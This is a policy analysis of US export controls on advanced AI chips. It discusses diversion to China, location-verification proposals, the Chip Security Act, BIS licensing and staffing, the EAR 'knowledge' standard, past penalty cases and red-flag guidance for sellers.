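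CNAS proposes requiring buyers to pass this test within a month of shipment and regularly after that. It also proposes that anyone who starts a transaction involving a foreign company or place report it to BIS within a month if the transaction changes the ownership or location of more than 100 controlled items. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory and require exporters to tell BIS if the checks no longer confirmed that a chip was outside the countries of concern.

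Nvidia objects that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text explicitly forbids all three. The method CNAS describes gives the chip designer no data beyond a rough location. Nvidia is now making some customers use its own location software, so it can hardly object to location checks as such, though it may still reasonably object to Congress dictating how they work.

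A more serious problem is that monitoring reveals a loss only after it has happened. IAPS adds that chip-based checks show little while the hardware is in transit or in a warehouse. Neither an on-site inspection nor a timing check shows who is renting the chips. Monitoring can still limit the damage, since a seller that notices the first missing batch can cancel the next order and alert BIS. IAPS suggests using the cheap timing check first, then video or an on-site inspection if something looks odd.

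This works only if the seller treats a missing chip as a warning. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six servers, with a list price of roughly $3 million. There could be an innocent explanation, such as repairs or poor record-keeping, but when the hardware is worth that much, a seller should at least find out why it can't be located.

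### Answering for diversion without fault

None of these lawmakers or think tanks clearly argues that a seller should be punished for diversion it could not have prevented. Mast and, in most of her criticisms, Warren allege fault. Banks and Warren come closest when they ask for automatic revocation. The licence would be revoked if an intermediary broke its commitments, however careful the seller had been. The seller would lose the business but would not be fined or prosecuted.

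The obvious objection is that it seems unfair to punish a careful seller for a stranger's lies. Nvidia and other US companies have long said that they cannot control their entire distribution chain, as The Decoder noted in its account of a 2024 New York Times investigation. Sellers also have less reason to be careful if the penalty is the same whether or not they are.

One reply is that the government grants export licences for its own reasons and can withdraw them without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The seller also chooses its intermediaries and earns money from them, so it is better placed than the public to bear the consequences of a bad choice. This is a reasonable defence of revoking a licence, but it would be a much weaker defence of a fine or a prosecution.

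Automatic revocation could also discourage the monitoring that the senators want. A seller that reports a missing server might lose its licence, while one that never looks might keep it. Banks and Warren partly avoid this by calling for independent audits, so that discovery would not depend on the seller's honesty. Their proposal would be stronger if a seller that promptly reported a breach could keep its licences for other customers.

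## The case that governments, not companies, must stop diversion

The government-duty position is that company checks cannot stop diversion, so stopping it must depend mainly on licences, official inspections and location checks. People who otherwise disagree have made statements that support it. Huang said that no company alone can stop smuggling, and Banks and Warren demanded BIS inspections. Few people think governments should act alone, since almost everyone wants sellers to keep screening buyers.

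### What a government can do that a seller cannot

A buyer that one seller refuses can try another. BIS can stop every seller at once by adding the buyer to its Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive specified US-controlled goods without a licence. Officials can also refuse a licence based on intelligence that they would never show to a company.

Governments can also put pressure on one another, whereas a company like Nvidia has no comparable way to pressure a country like Malaysia. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

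The government has less of an advantage over companies in on-site inspections. US officials have no police powers in Malaysia, so a BIS inspector generally needs the cooperation of the buyer and the local authorities. But a buyer has more to lose by refusing BIS than by refusing Nvidia, because it risks losing every US supplier rather than only Nvidia.

Supporters also argue that sellers have a motive to ignore diversion and officials do not. This is only partly true, because revenue and diplomacy can influence governments too. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could ship H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the sales, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, described to the Senate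 Banking Committee a rule that would have extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by a listed one. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, which Feith said let restricted Chinese companies keep buying through affiliates.

### Licences for five countries

On 16 November 2026, BIS announced a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries, which shifts the decision about most buyers there from the seller to an official. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Commerce Secretary will probably need that power, since smugglers can easily move to other countries.

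The exemption for American buyers spares BIS from reviewing every American cloud company's overseas data centre. But the seller has to work out whether the buyer is really American, so whether the government reviews a sale depends on the seller's own check of who owns the buyer. Hao Global had an address in Houston and a customer in Shenzhen. If a similar front company ordered servers for Malaysia and the seller accepted its claim to the exemption, BIS would receive a report from the seller instead of a licence application.

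Officials also depend on sellers when they do review a sale. According to Inquisitr, the House Foreign Affairs Committee found that Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application to sell H200-class chips to Chinese companies. If BIS relies on such ratings, its licence review adds little to the seller's own assessment.

Licensing is also slow. Nvidia says the review of H200 sales to China took more than half a year. Applications to sell to Malaysia may well move faster, but a Malaysian cloud company that had to wait as long would be paying for an empty data centre.

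### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some tracking of chips instead of leaving it to Nvidia's discretion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require, for advanced chips sent abroad, a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably reveal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

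Under the revised text, Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a timing check of the kind CNAS describes or a programme of periodic on-site audits. A bill that began as a mandate for location checks might therefore not produce any. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, which would give a dishonest operator time to prepare. The criticism is fair, but Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rules.

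Congress has not yet passed the Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so this is a good way to get a measure into law. On 3 December Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval that three chip-export bills needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since negotiators were discussing it for the package in November, but as of 4 December Congress had not released the text.

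The industry has opposed the bill. But according to an MIT Technology Review report that Newsroom America summarised in November, Nvidia privately told the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Foster, that the tracking requirements were technically feasible. If that is true, the remaining dispute is mainly about cost and control. Under the Act, Commerce would set the requirement, but companies would still have to build the mechanism or arrange the audits. Nvidia's location software, whose results BIS will be able to audit, already divides the work in a similar way.

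### Whether BIS has enough people

BIS is small for the job it would have if governments, not companies, had to stop diversion. Its export control officers, who work abroad and monitor foreign buyers, carried out more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). As of 2025 BIS had only 11 such officers, and dozens of countries had none. If about 11 officers did all the checks, each averaged one every two working days. The checks covered every kind of dual-use good, not just AI chips. BIS also processed more than 45,000 licence applications in 2024.

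BIS is trying to add staff. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted to increase the number of officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). For fiscal 2027, BIS requested money to increase that number from 25 to more than 65 and to hire 290 special agents, according to Mondaq's *More guards, no guides*. The request totaled $450 million, compared with $235 million the year before.

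Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that the 290 new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Past results are encouraging, since BIS's enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $192 million in penalties and more than $81 million in forfeitures, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. But the new agents may each bring in less than the existing ones, and fines usually come long after the chips have gone.

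It is also hard to say how many staff BIS needs. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, even though its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024. BIS's 2027 budget request concentrates on enforcement, and Mondaq's commentary criticises BIS for not mentioning plans to build up licensing and guidance. BIS made the request months before it decided to require licences for five more countries, which will presumably bring many more applications.

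Extra inspectors would not stop smugglers from staging inspections either. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a Taiwanese broker, Willy Sun, and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Sun then allegedly posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). He pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026. If the account is accurate, the smugglers prepared for a government inspector much as they had for the company's auditors.

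### When officials are slow or unclear

Feith summed up the government's record in June 2026 as "Massive smuggling, minimal response". New additions to the Entity List were on course for their lowest total in a decade, and Feith knew of no major new investigation in Southeast Asia since the Supermicro indictment. (The government may of course have been running investigations that it had not announced.)

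A seller can sometimes act sooner than the government. Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed in October 2025. More than a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that Treasury and three other agencies had wanted the company on the Entity List for months, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026), but Commerce had not acted. A seller that waited for officials to identify bad customers would have kept supplying Megaspeed, although no one has proved that the company diverted any chips.

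Officials may also have left sellers unsure of the law, a problem that customer screening cannot fix. Feith argues that BIS apparently opened a gap when it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, letting Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore buy Blackwell chips. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales need a licence. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) called this a clarification, not a new curb, and BIS treats the requirement as one that already existed. But Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, so it is at least arguable that the gap existed.

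### How BIS handled H200 sales to China

The H200 licences are the best available test of how BIS decides when it alone is responsible. Teter testified that around early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for the sales. Teter passed the conditions to Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and the companies sent back edits. He combined the edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with several US agencies, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

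Some of this has a reasonable explanation. BIS needed to know whether buyers could meet the conditions, such as screening remote users, and Nvidia was in touch with the buyers. Agencies often consult industry, but usually in public, as BIS did when it invited comments on its November rule. These drafts went privately to the companies that the conditions would restrain, through a seller that wanted the sales to go ahead. The committee did not say which edits BIS accepted, so it is unclear how far they weakened the final terms.

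Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. BIS had approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

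EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the tables, which date from 11 May, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", so they do not show that 879,000 chips went to companies linked to China's military. Press reports identify four of the buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, as being on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Together they had approval for 272,000 chips, or about 31 percent. The Pentagon added some approved buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. Nvidia says it made "limited shipments" under the programme, all of them authorised, and has since stopped.

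A BIS spokesperson defended the procedure, saying that the records reflected a "long track record of transparency with Congress" and that the January 2026 rule imposed significant extra security requirements on applicants, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The spokesperson also told CNBC that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. A stronger point in BIS's favour came from Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who said it had approved only about one chip in four. Neither reply explains why BIS considered these buyers acceptable.

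Nvidia's applications also named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times found that they had empty offices and ties to sanctioned companies. Teter confirmed that Chinese buyers had asked Nvidia to use the two firms as facilitators, and questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. It does matter, because a licence to supply Alibaba does not permit Nvidia to supply whoever Alibaba's intermediary chooses.

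A licensed sale is not diversion, so these records are weak evidence of how well BIS catches smugglers, but they weaken the assumption that officials will judge buyers better than sellers do. Each party has accused the other's administration of approving applications too readily. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that licences "were being rubber-stamped" before the Trump administration. Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, said the agency now seemed to approve chips for China "with little scrutiny". Senators can question Lutnick about the licences on 17 December.

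### Where the three positions part

Governments have powers that sellers lack, but they rely on sellers for much of what they know. The dispute is therefore about how much a seller must do before and after officials get involved, which depends on several questions that evidence can help answer.

The most basic question is what the law already requires. If "knowledge" under the EAR covers a seller that ignored obvious signs, much of what supporters of a duty to know want is already law, and the remaining problem is enforcement. If a seller may safely rely on a buyer's signed statement, anyone who wants sellers to do more has to get the rules changed.

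The argument that sellers should have only a limited duty to prevent diversion is convincing if the smugglers' story would have satisfied a sensible compliance officer at the time, but much less so if the seller had contrary facts in its own files.

Dummy servers and swapped labels may fool even careful inspectors. If they do so regularly, requiring inspections achieves little, no matter who does them, and checks built into the chip become more attractive.

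Once a distributor resells a server, Nvidia or Supermicro can find out where it went only if their contracts let them question, audit and cut off companies further down the chain. Government licensing has to cover the companies that those contracts do not reach.

The hardest question about liability is whether the threat of fines and lawsuits would make sellers check their buyers more carefully or lead them to keep fewer records and ask fewer questions.

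## What counts as knowledge in US export law

US export law already covers a seller that ignored obvious signs of diversion, but generally not one that was merely careless. This distinction depends largely on the word "knowledge", which has a broader meaning in the EAR than in everyday speech, so a server maker can have knowledge of a diversion even if nobody told it.

Knowledge matters most for what happens after a sale. A company that exports a chip without a required licence breaks the rules whatever it knew, but if a customer breaks the rules later, the seller is usually liable only if it had knowledge.

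### The definition and its parts

In section 772.1 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge of a circumstance to include both positive knowledge that it exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Under this definition, a sales manager knows that servers are going to Shenzhen if her customer has told her so, or if she has seen enough to think it very likely even without being told.

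Awareness is hard to prove, so the definition also lets officials infer it from two kinds of evidence. The first is conscious disregard of known facts, as when a manager reads that the buyer's "data centre" is an empty shop and ships anyway. The second is wilful avoidance of facts, as when a manager tells the buyer not to send photographs of the site.

BIS does not say how high a "high probability" is. In 2004 it proposed in the Federal Register to replace the phrase with "more likely than not" and to add a "reasonable person" standard. Under that standard, a seller might have had knowledge if a reasonable person in its place would have suspected diversion, even if the seller did not. The current definition contains neither change, so it still depends on what the seller was actually aware of. BIS lists "reason to know" as a variant of "knowledge", and lawyers normally use that phrase for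 things a person should have worked out. But the definition covers the variants too, so a seller has a decent argument that carelessness is not enough.

The "high probability" standard entered the main US law against foreign bribery in 1988 and the EAR in 1996, according to NYU Compliance and Enforcement. In bribery cases, it covers companies that pay a local agent and prefer not to learn how the agent wins contracts. A chipmaker that sells through a distributor and prefers not to learn who the distributor's customers are is in much the same position.

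It is less clear when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. The definition does not address this, as Export Law Blog pointed out in discussing Amplifier Research, a company that BIS had charged with acting with knowledge. BIS does address it in its "Know Your Customer" guidance in *Part 732*, where it warns that an employee's knowledge "can be imputed to a firm so as to make it liable". BIS also states there that the guidance does not change or interpret the EAR, so a company could contest the point. The company would probably lose, since American courts routinely hold companies responsible for what their employees learn at work.

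### Wilful blindness

Wilful avoidance resembles wilful blindness, an older criminal law doctrine that courts developed so that defendants could not escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it; recklessness and negligence are not enough.

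The EAR definition is somewhat broader, because officials can also infer awareness from conscious disregard, without showing that anyone took steps to avoid learning more. A lack of curiosity meets neither test. Brian Mast has accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness", but to prove that in court, prosecutors would need evidence that Huang believed diversion was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.

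In its guidance, BIS gives the example of a company that avoids knowledge by instructing its sales force to tell potential customers not to discuss the actual end use, end user or destination. This policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

### Where knowledge matters and where it does not

Civil liability for a company's own shipments does not depend on fault. Section 764.2(a), in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 764*, bans any transaction contrary to the EAR and does not mention knowledge. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court agreed that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving knowledge. A server maker that has shipped to a Malaysian-owned cloud company without a licence since 19 November 2026 has therefore committed a violation, even if its compliance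 staff honestly misread the new rule.

Other bans apply only to people who act knowingly. General Prohibition Five, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, bars a company from "knowingly" exporting goods for certain end uses or to certain end users without a licence.

General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport or service a controlled item with knowledge that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with it. No licence exception applies to this prohibition. Section 764.2(e) makes acting with that knowledge a separate violation and also covers negotiating such a deal.

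This means that someone else's violation can make a chip seller's ordinary business illegal. A server maker may not fill an order if it knows that the buyer will smuggle the servers to China. If it learns of the smuggling only after delivery, it did not make the original sale with knowledge, but it may not repair those servers. Nvidia's policy of refusing to support diverted hardware is therefore also a legal obligation whenever it knows the hardware was diverted. The same ban applies to the bank that finances a deal, the freight company that carries the servers and the data centre that runs them.

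Section 764.2(b) separately forbids causing or aiding a violation. It does not mention knowledge either, but it would be hard to show that a seller had aided a diversion it knew nothing about.

Knowing about a violation doesn't generally oblige a company to report it. Under section 764.4, a person who learns of one "may notify" BIS. If Nvidia merely suspected Megaspeed, that section did not require it to tell the government when it stopped supplying the company. But anyone who has made a statement to BIS, for example in a licence application, must report a change in any material fact as soon as they receive information that would alert "a reasonably prudent person" to it. BIS proposed a similar standard for knowledge in general in 2004 but did not adopt it. More sellers will now have this reporting duty, because sales to most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries need a licence.

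An export violation is a crime only if it is wilful. Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, even if they didn't know which regulation it broke. A manager who knows that servers are going to Shenzhen but believes this is legal may have exposed the company to a civil penalty without committing a crime.

### The maximum penalties

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025). The fixed amount usually rises with inflation, but agencies kept the 2025 figures for 2026 because a government shutdown interrupted the price data needed to adjust them (Baker McKenzie, *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*). BIS can also ban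 a company from exporting, which would hurt Nvidia or Supermicro far more than a fine.

The maximum civil penalty is the same whether or not the company had knowledge. Knowledge mainly affects how much of that maximum BIS demands for a company's own unlicensed exports, but it usually determines whether a seller is liable for a customer's later violation.

The export control statute sets a maximum criminal penalty of a $1 million fine for each violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. For a large company, the civil penalty can therefore be much larger than the criminal fine, although other federal law lets courts impose criminal fines of up to twice the gain or loss from an offence.

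David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the financial penalties were too low to deter violators. He compared the fixed amount of about $374,000 with roughly $1.2 million per transaction under the rules for weapons exports (Peters 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). His complaint is reasonable for cheap components but has little bearing on AI servers, because the penalty can instead be twice the transaction value. That exceeds the fixed amount once a sale is worth more than about $187,000, roughly what Hao Global paid for a single baseboard.

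### No general duty to ask

Without a red flag, a seller has no general duty to investigate. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters that in such cases "there is no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify" or otherwise check what the customer says. This is the strongest legal support for the position that sellers have only a limited duty.

The EAR make some exceptions that expressly require a check, such as the conditions on H200 sales to China. In September 2025 BIS added another for exporters that know a foreign party has an owner on the Entity List. They had to find out the size of that owner's stake or, if they could not, obtain any licence that the owner's status required. BIS suspended this duty for a year in November 2025.

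If there is a red flag, the seller must look into the suspicious circumstance and decide whether what it learns explains it. If so, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the seller should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait for a response. A seller that ships anyway risks BIS finding that it had knowledge.

In practice, the rule is stricter for AI chip sellers than it sounds. BIS treats uncertainty about the ultimate owner or user as a red flag, particularly for advanced computing items, because a seller would normally know who that was. If a distributor orders AI servers without saying who will run them, the seller therefore has reason to ask and should not ship until it gets an answer, though it may rely on what the distributor says.

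### How BIS can put sellers on notice

BIS can remove doubt by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a licence. The letter itself imposes the requirement, so the recipient's view of the risk no longer matters. On 25 September 2020 BIS sent one to Applied Materials, a US maker of chip-making equipment, about sales to SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) gives the reason as an unacceptable risk of diversion to military use in China. Nvidia also learned of the August 2022 restriction on its A100 and H100 chips from a government notice, weeks before BIS published its general rules.

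A public notice usually creates no new licence requirement, but BIS can use it to announce that a violation is highly probable. Anyone who has read the notice will find it hard to claim they were unaware of that risk.

*Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 13 May 2025, presumes that the prohibition covers three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS reasoned that advanced chips designed by Chinese companies were probably made with US software or equipment, so making them probably required a US licence. Without that licence, the chips were probably the product of a violation. Even using one of these chips without authorisation could lead to a penalty, wherever the user is. BIS advised companies to have their suppliers confirm that the necessary licences existed, and exempted people who obtain a chip only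 to test what it can do.

On the same day, BIS published its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), which addresses training AI models for companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. Under the statement, a seller may need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if it has knowledge that the company will use the chips for such training, and a US person who supports the training may need one too. BIS based this on existing rules against helping foreign military intelligence or programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the statement applies when there is knowledge that the model will serve one of those purposes. Strictly, then, a seller would need to have knowledge of both the training and the model's military-intelligence or weapons use. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not seem to be covered.

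Lawyers nevertheless took the statement seriously. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described it as notice to exporters that access to these chips could enable such uses. The May documents also included a list of red flags. Hughes Hubbard (2025), another law firm, expected BIS to build on these documents to bring cases based on awareness of a high probability.

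*US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, a commentary published by Mondaq, goes further and argues that the guidance documents "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community". That is plausible for the Huawei notice, which names the products, so a buyer who has read it needs no other information. It is much less convincing for the statement on AI training, because a seller who has read it still doesn't know what a particular cloud company in Johor does for its tenants. The seller would need to know some fact about that company before BIS could say it was aware of a high probability.

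For data centres above the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, BIS no longer has to show what the models are for, but it must still show that the seller had knowledge of whom the data centre served.

### One order for 500 servers

Suppose a US server maker receives an order from a new reseller in Osaka for 500 eight-GPU servers at $500,000 each, or $250 million in all. The reseller names a nearby data centre as the end user and signs a statement that the servers will stay in Japan. The sale ordinarily needs no licence, so the server maker ships the order. Four months later the reseller sends all 500 servers to Shenzhen without a licence.

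The server maker's liability depends largely on what its sales manager had read before the servers left.

| What the sales manager had read | Knowledge under the EAR | Civil liability | Criminal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order and a consistent set of papers | None | Probably none | None |
| An email asking for crates suitable for a flight to Hong Kong, which the manager never queried | Probably, through conscious disregard | Probably, for acting with knowledge | Possible, but hard to prove |
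| The subject line "Shenzhen installation plan", after which the manager deleted the email and asked the reseller to stop sending details | Yes, through wilful avoidance | Yes, with a heavier penalty likely | A real risk for the manager and the company |
| An email stating that the servers were for a company in Shenzhen and that nobody had a licence | Yes, positive knowledge | Yes, for acting with knowledge and probably for aiding the violation | Likely, if the manager knew the sale was unlawful |

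Even in the first version, the server maker is not entirely safe. BIS lists a customer with little or no business background as a red flag, so a new reseller placing a $250 million order needs either a real trading history or a good explanation. BIS might also rely on a rule, cited in the Applied Materials order, that treats an export passing through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination. If the servers were always bound for Shenzhen, BIS could argue that the server maker itself exported them to China without a licence, and BIS would not need to prove knowledge. The server maker would reply that it had sold to a buyer in Japan and that BIS's own guidance allowed it to rely on the buyer's word. The server maker seems to have the better argument, but the guidance doesn't fully protect it because it doesn't change the regulations.

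In the second version, the manager might have protected the company by asking the reseller about the packing instructions. Perhaps the reseller wanted to send a single server to its testing centre in Hong Kong, which would itself need a licence, or had copied the instructions from another order. If the manager had received a credible answer, the server maker could have shipped with much less risk. The crates alone do not prove that she thought diversion highly probable, but BIS could also cite the size of the order and the fact that the reseller was new.

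The third version would be harder to judge if the email had sat unread among several hundred others. BIS once charged a company, Unisol, with acting with knowledge after the company received a warning, and GW Thompson Law asked whether an outside tip-off is enough if the recipient may not have read it. An unread email should not be enough, at least on its own, because nobody knows what it says. But BIS says that failing to set up procedures for getting such information to responsible senior officials could itself count as self-blinding, so a company that receives tips and has nobody to read them is taking a risk.

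In the fourth version, the server maker probably can't avoid liability by showing that the manager hid the email from its compliance staff, because her knowledge can count as the company's. Otherwise a company could protect itself by keeping its compliance staff ignorant, though the result seems harsh on them.

The maximum civil penalty is $500 million in every version that creates liability. If the reseller were a Malaysian company in Kuala Lumpur, the server maker would now need a licence, and shipping without one would be a violation even in the first version.

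### Three companies that paid

Three large penalties against technology companies show how BIS uses these rules against sellers that were not themselves smuggling rings.

Seagate, a maker of hard drives, agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million for selling drives to Huawei, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. AMAT Fined 360 Billion Won for Exporting Semiconductor Equipment to China*. BIS counts this as its largest "stand-alone" penalty, a category that excludes the $1 billion that ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, agreed to pay in 2018. In August 2020, BIS had extended the foreign direct product rule to cover more foreign-made goods sold to Huawei. Seagate's two rivals stopped selling drives to Huawei, but Seagate publicly said it would continue. It knew who its customer was but took the view that the rule did not cover its drives. BIS alleged that Seagate had considered only the last stage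 of manufacturing instead of the whole process, and charged it with engaging in prohibited conduct, which requires no knowledge. The drives were worth about $1.1 billion, and the penalty was roughly 14 percent of the maximum.

Applied Materials also made a legal mistake and paid the maximum penalty. In spring 2020, its trade compliance group started planning to move some production of ion implanters, which are used to make chips, from Massachusetts to South Korea in case the government restricted sales to customers such as SMIC. The day after the "is informed" letter arrived, a manager told employees "we need to go into hyper drive" on the Korean plan. The company then shipped partly built machines and nearly all the remaining parts to Korea, finished them there and sent them to SMIC without a licence. It reasoned that the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" the machines into foreign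 goods, but that test comes from customs law and is not in the EAR.

Applied Materials therefore knew its customer, knew about the restriction and had received a personal warning, but it misunderstood the law, as BIS accepted in the order. BIS charged it with 54 counts of prohibited conduct and two attempts, none of which required knowledge. The penalty was $252,500,300, twice the value of the equipment ($126,250,150). The company must also complete two audits of its compliance programme, and faces a suspended three-year ban on exporting. BIS said when it announced the settlement that the responsible compliance staff and senior executives no longer work at the company. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the Justice Department and the securities regulator closed their investigations without action.

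The case shows that a company can owe the maximum penalty without anyone proving that it knew it was breaking the law. The violation was still more than an innocent mistake. The company's automated system blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block whenever a machine passed their checklist. Managers feared losing $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales if they waited for licences.

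Cadence Design Systems, which makes software and hardware for designing chips, is the exception among the three because some of its employees knew who the real customer was. It sold to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015, through a front called Central South CAD Center. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that the two were the same customer and hid this from compliance staff. A sales executive told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay BIS $95 million for unlawful exports to listed organisations, and to plead guilty to criminal conspiracy. The combined total, after credits, was a little over $140 million.

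Cadence is the most useful precedent for chip sellers because the buyer was disguised and the company's compliance staff did not have all the facts. That resembles the fourth version of the Osaka order. But Cadence's own employees had recognised the buyer as a front, whereas in many AI chip cases the seller says the front deceived it.

### Whether anyone has paid for a customer's customer

Seagate and Applied Materials supplied the restricted company openly, and Cadence supplied it under a false name that Cadence employees understood. None of the three paid a penalty for a resale it didn't know about. When a distributor's customer smuggles servers, the original seller may have made a lawful shipment to a real business and not know who received the servers two sales later. The seller is then liable only if BIS can prove knowledge, or perhaps under the argument about exports that pass through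 another country.

A much smaller case may come closer. Peters told Congress that BIS had fined Exyte Management, which belongs to a group that builds chip factories, $1.5 million for "failing to prevent in-country transfers" to companies on the Entity List. That wording suggests BIS will sometimes penalise a company for what happens to goods after they reach the destination country. But one modest settlement is weak evidence that BIS would penalise a chipmaker whose distributor's customer had lied.

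No AI chipmaker or server maker appears to have paid a BIS penalty for AI chips that a customer's customer diverted. Peters named none in February 2026, although his list was not exhaustive. The AI chip cases he mentioned were criminal cases against alleged smugglers. BIS may have found no knowledge at the companies that sold the chips, may lack the staff to look for it, or may still be investigating. To win such a case, BIS would probably need evidence like the Osaka emails, showing what a particular employee had seen before a particular shipment left.

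## The warning signs regulators tell sellers to check

A seller of AI chips generally has to investigate a buyer only if there is a red flag. BIS has published a general list of red flags for all exporters and added to it for advanced chips. In May 2025, it also issued guidance with a separate list for the AI chip trade. BIS describes both lists as incomplete, so a seller can't ignore something suspicious just because it isn't listed.

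### The general list

BIS's general list of red flags is in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an appendix to the EAR that dates from 1996. It includes a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, and buyers who offer cash for something that companies normally finance, turn down routine installation, or want a product without knowing what it does. Other red flags are a freight company named as the final destination and a shipping route that makes no sense.

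Most of these warning signs also apply to AI servers. A buyer who declines installation and support for a rack of servers may be planning to send them somewhere the seller's engineers can't go. Vague delivery dates, which BIS also lists, are probably a weaker sign, because buyers can wait months for chips.

The warning against self-blinding covers only information that reaches a company "in the normal course of business", so it doesn't oblige a server maker to hire an investigator.

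### What BIS added for advanced chips

BIS did not change its list of red flags when it introduced its chip controls in October 2022. It added five in October 2023, eight in December 2024 and two in 2025, bringing the total to 29. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) summarises the eight added in December 2024.

Most of the additions concern making chips rather than selling them. For example, a foundry such as TSMC should look into an order from a company headquartered in China for a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. This warning sign doesn't help a distributor of finished servers.

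Server sellers can use some of the warning signs that BIS added in December 2024. Besides uncertainty about the ultimate owner, these include a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of an organisation on the Entity List, and a request to repair or upgrade an item that probably never had the licence it needed. For example, if a customer asks a technician to service an H100 server in Shenzhen, the location alone is a reason to ask how it got there.

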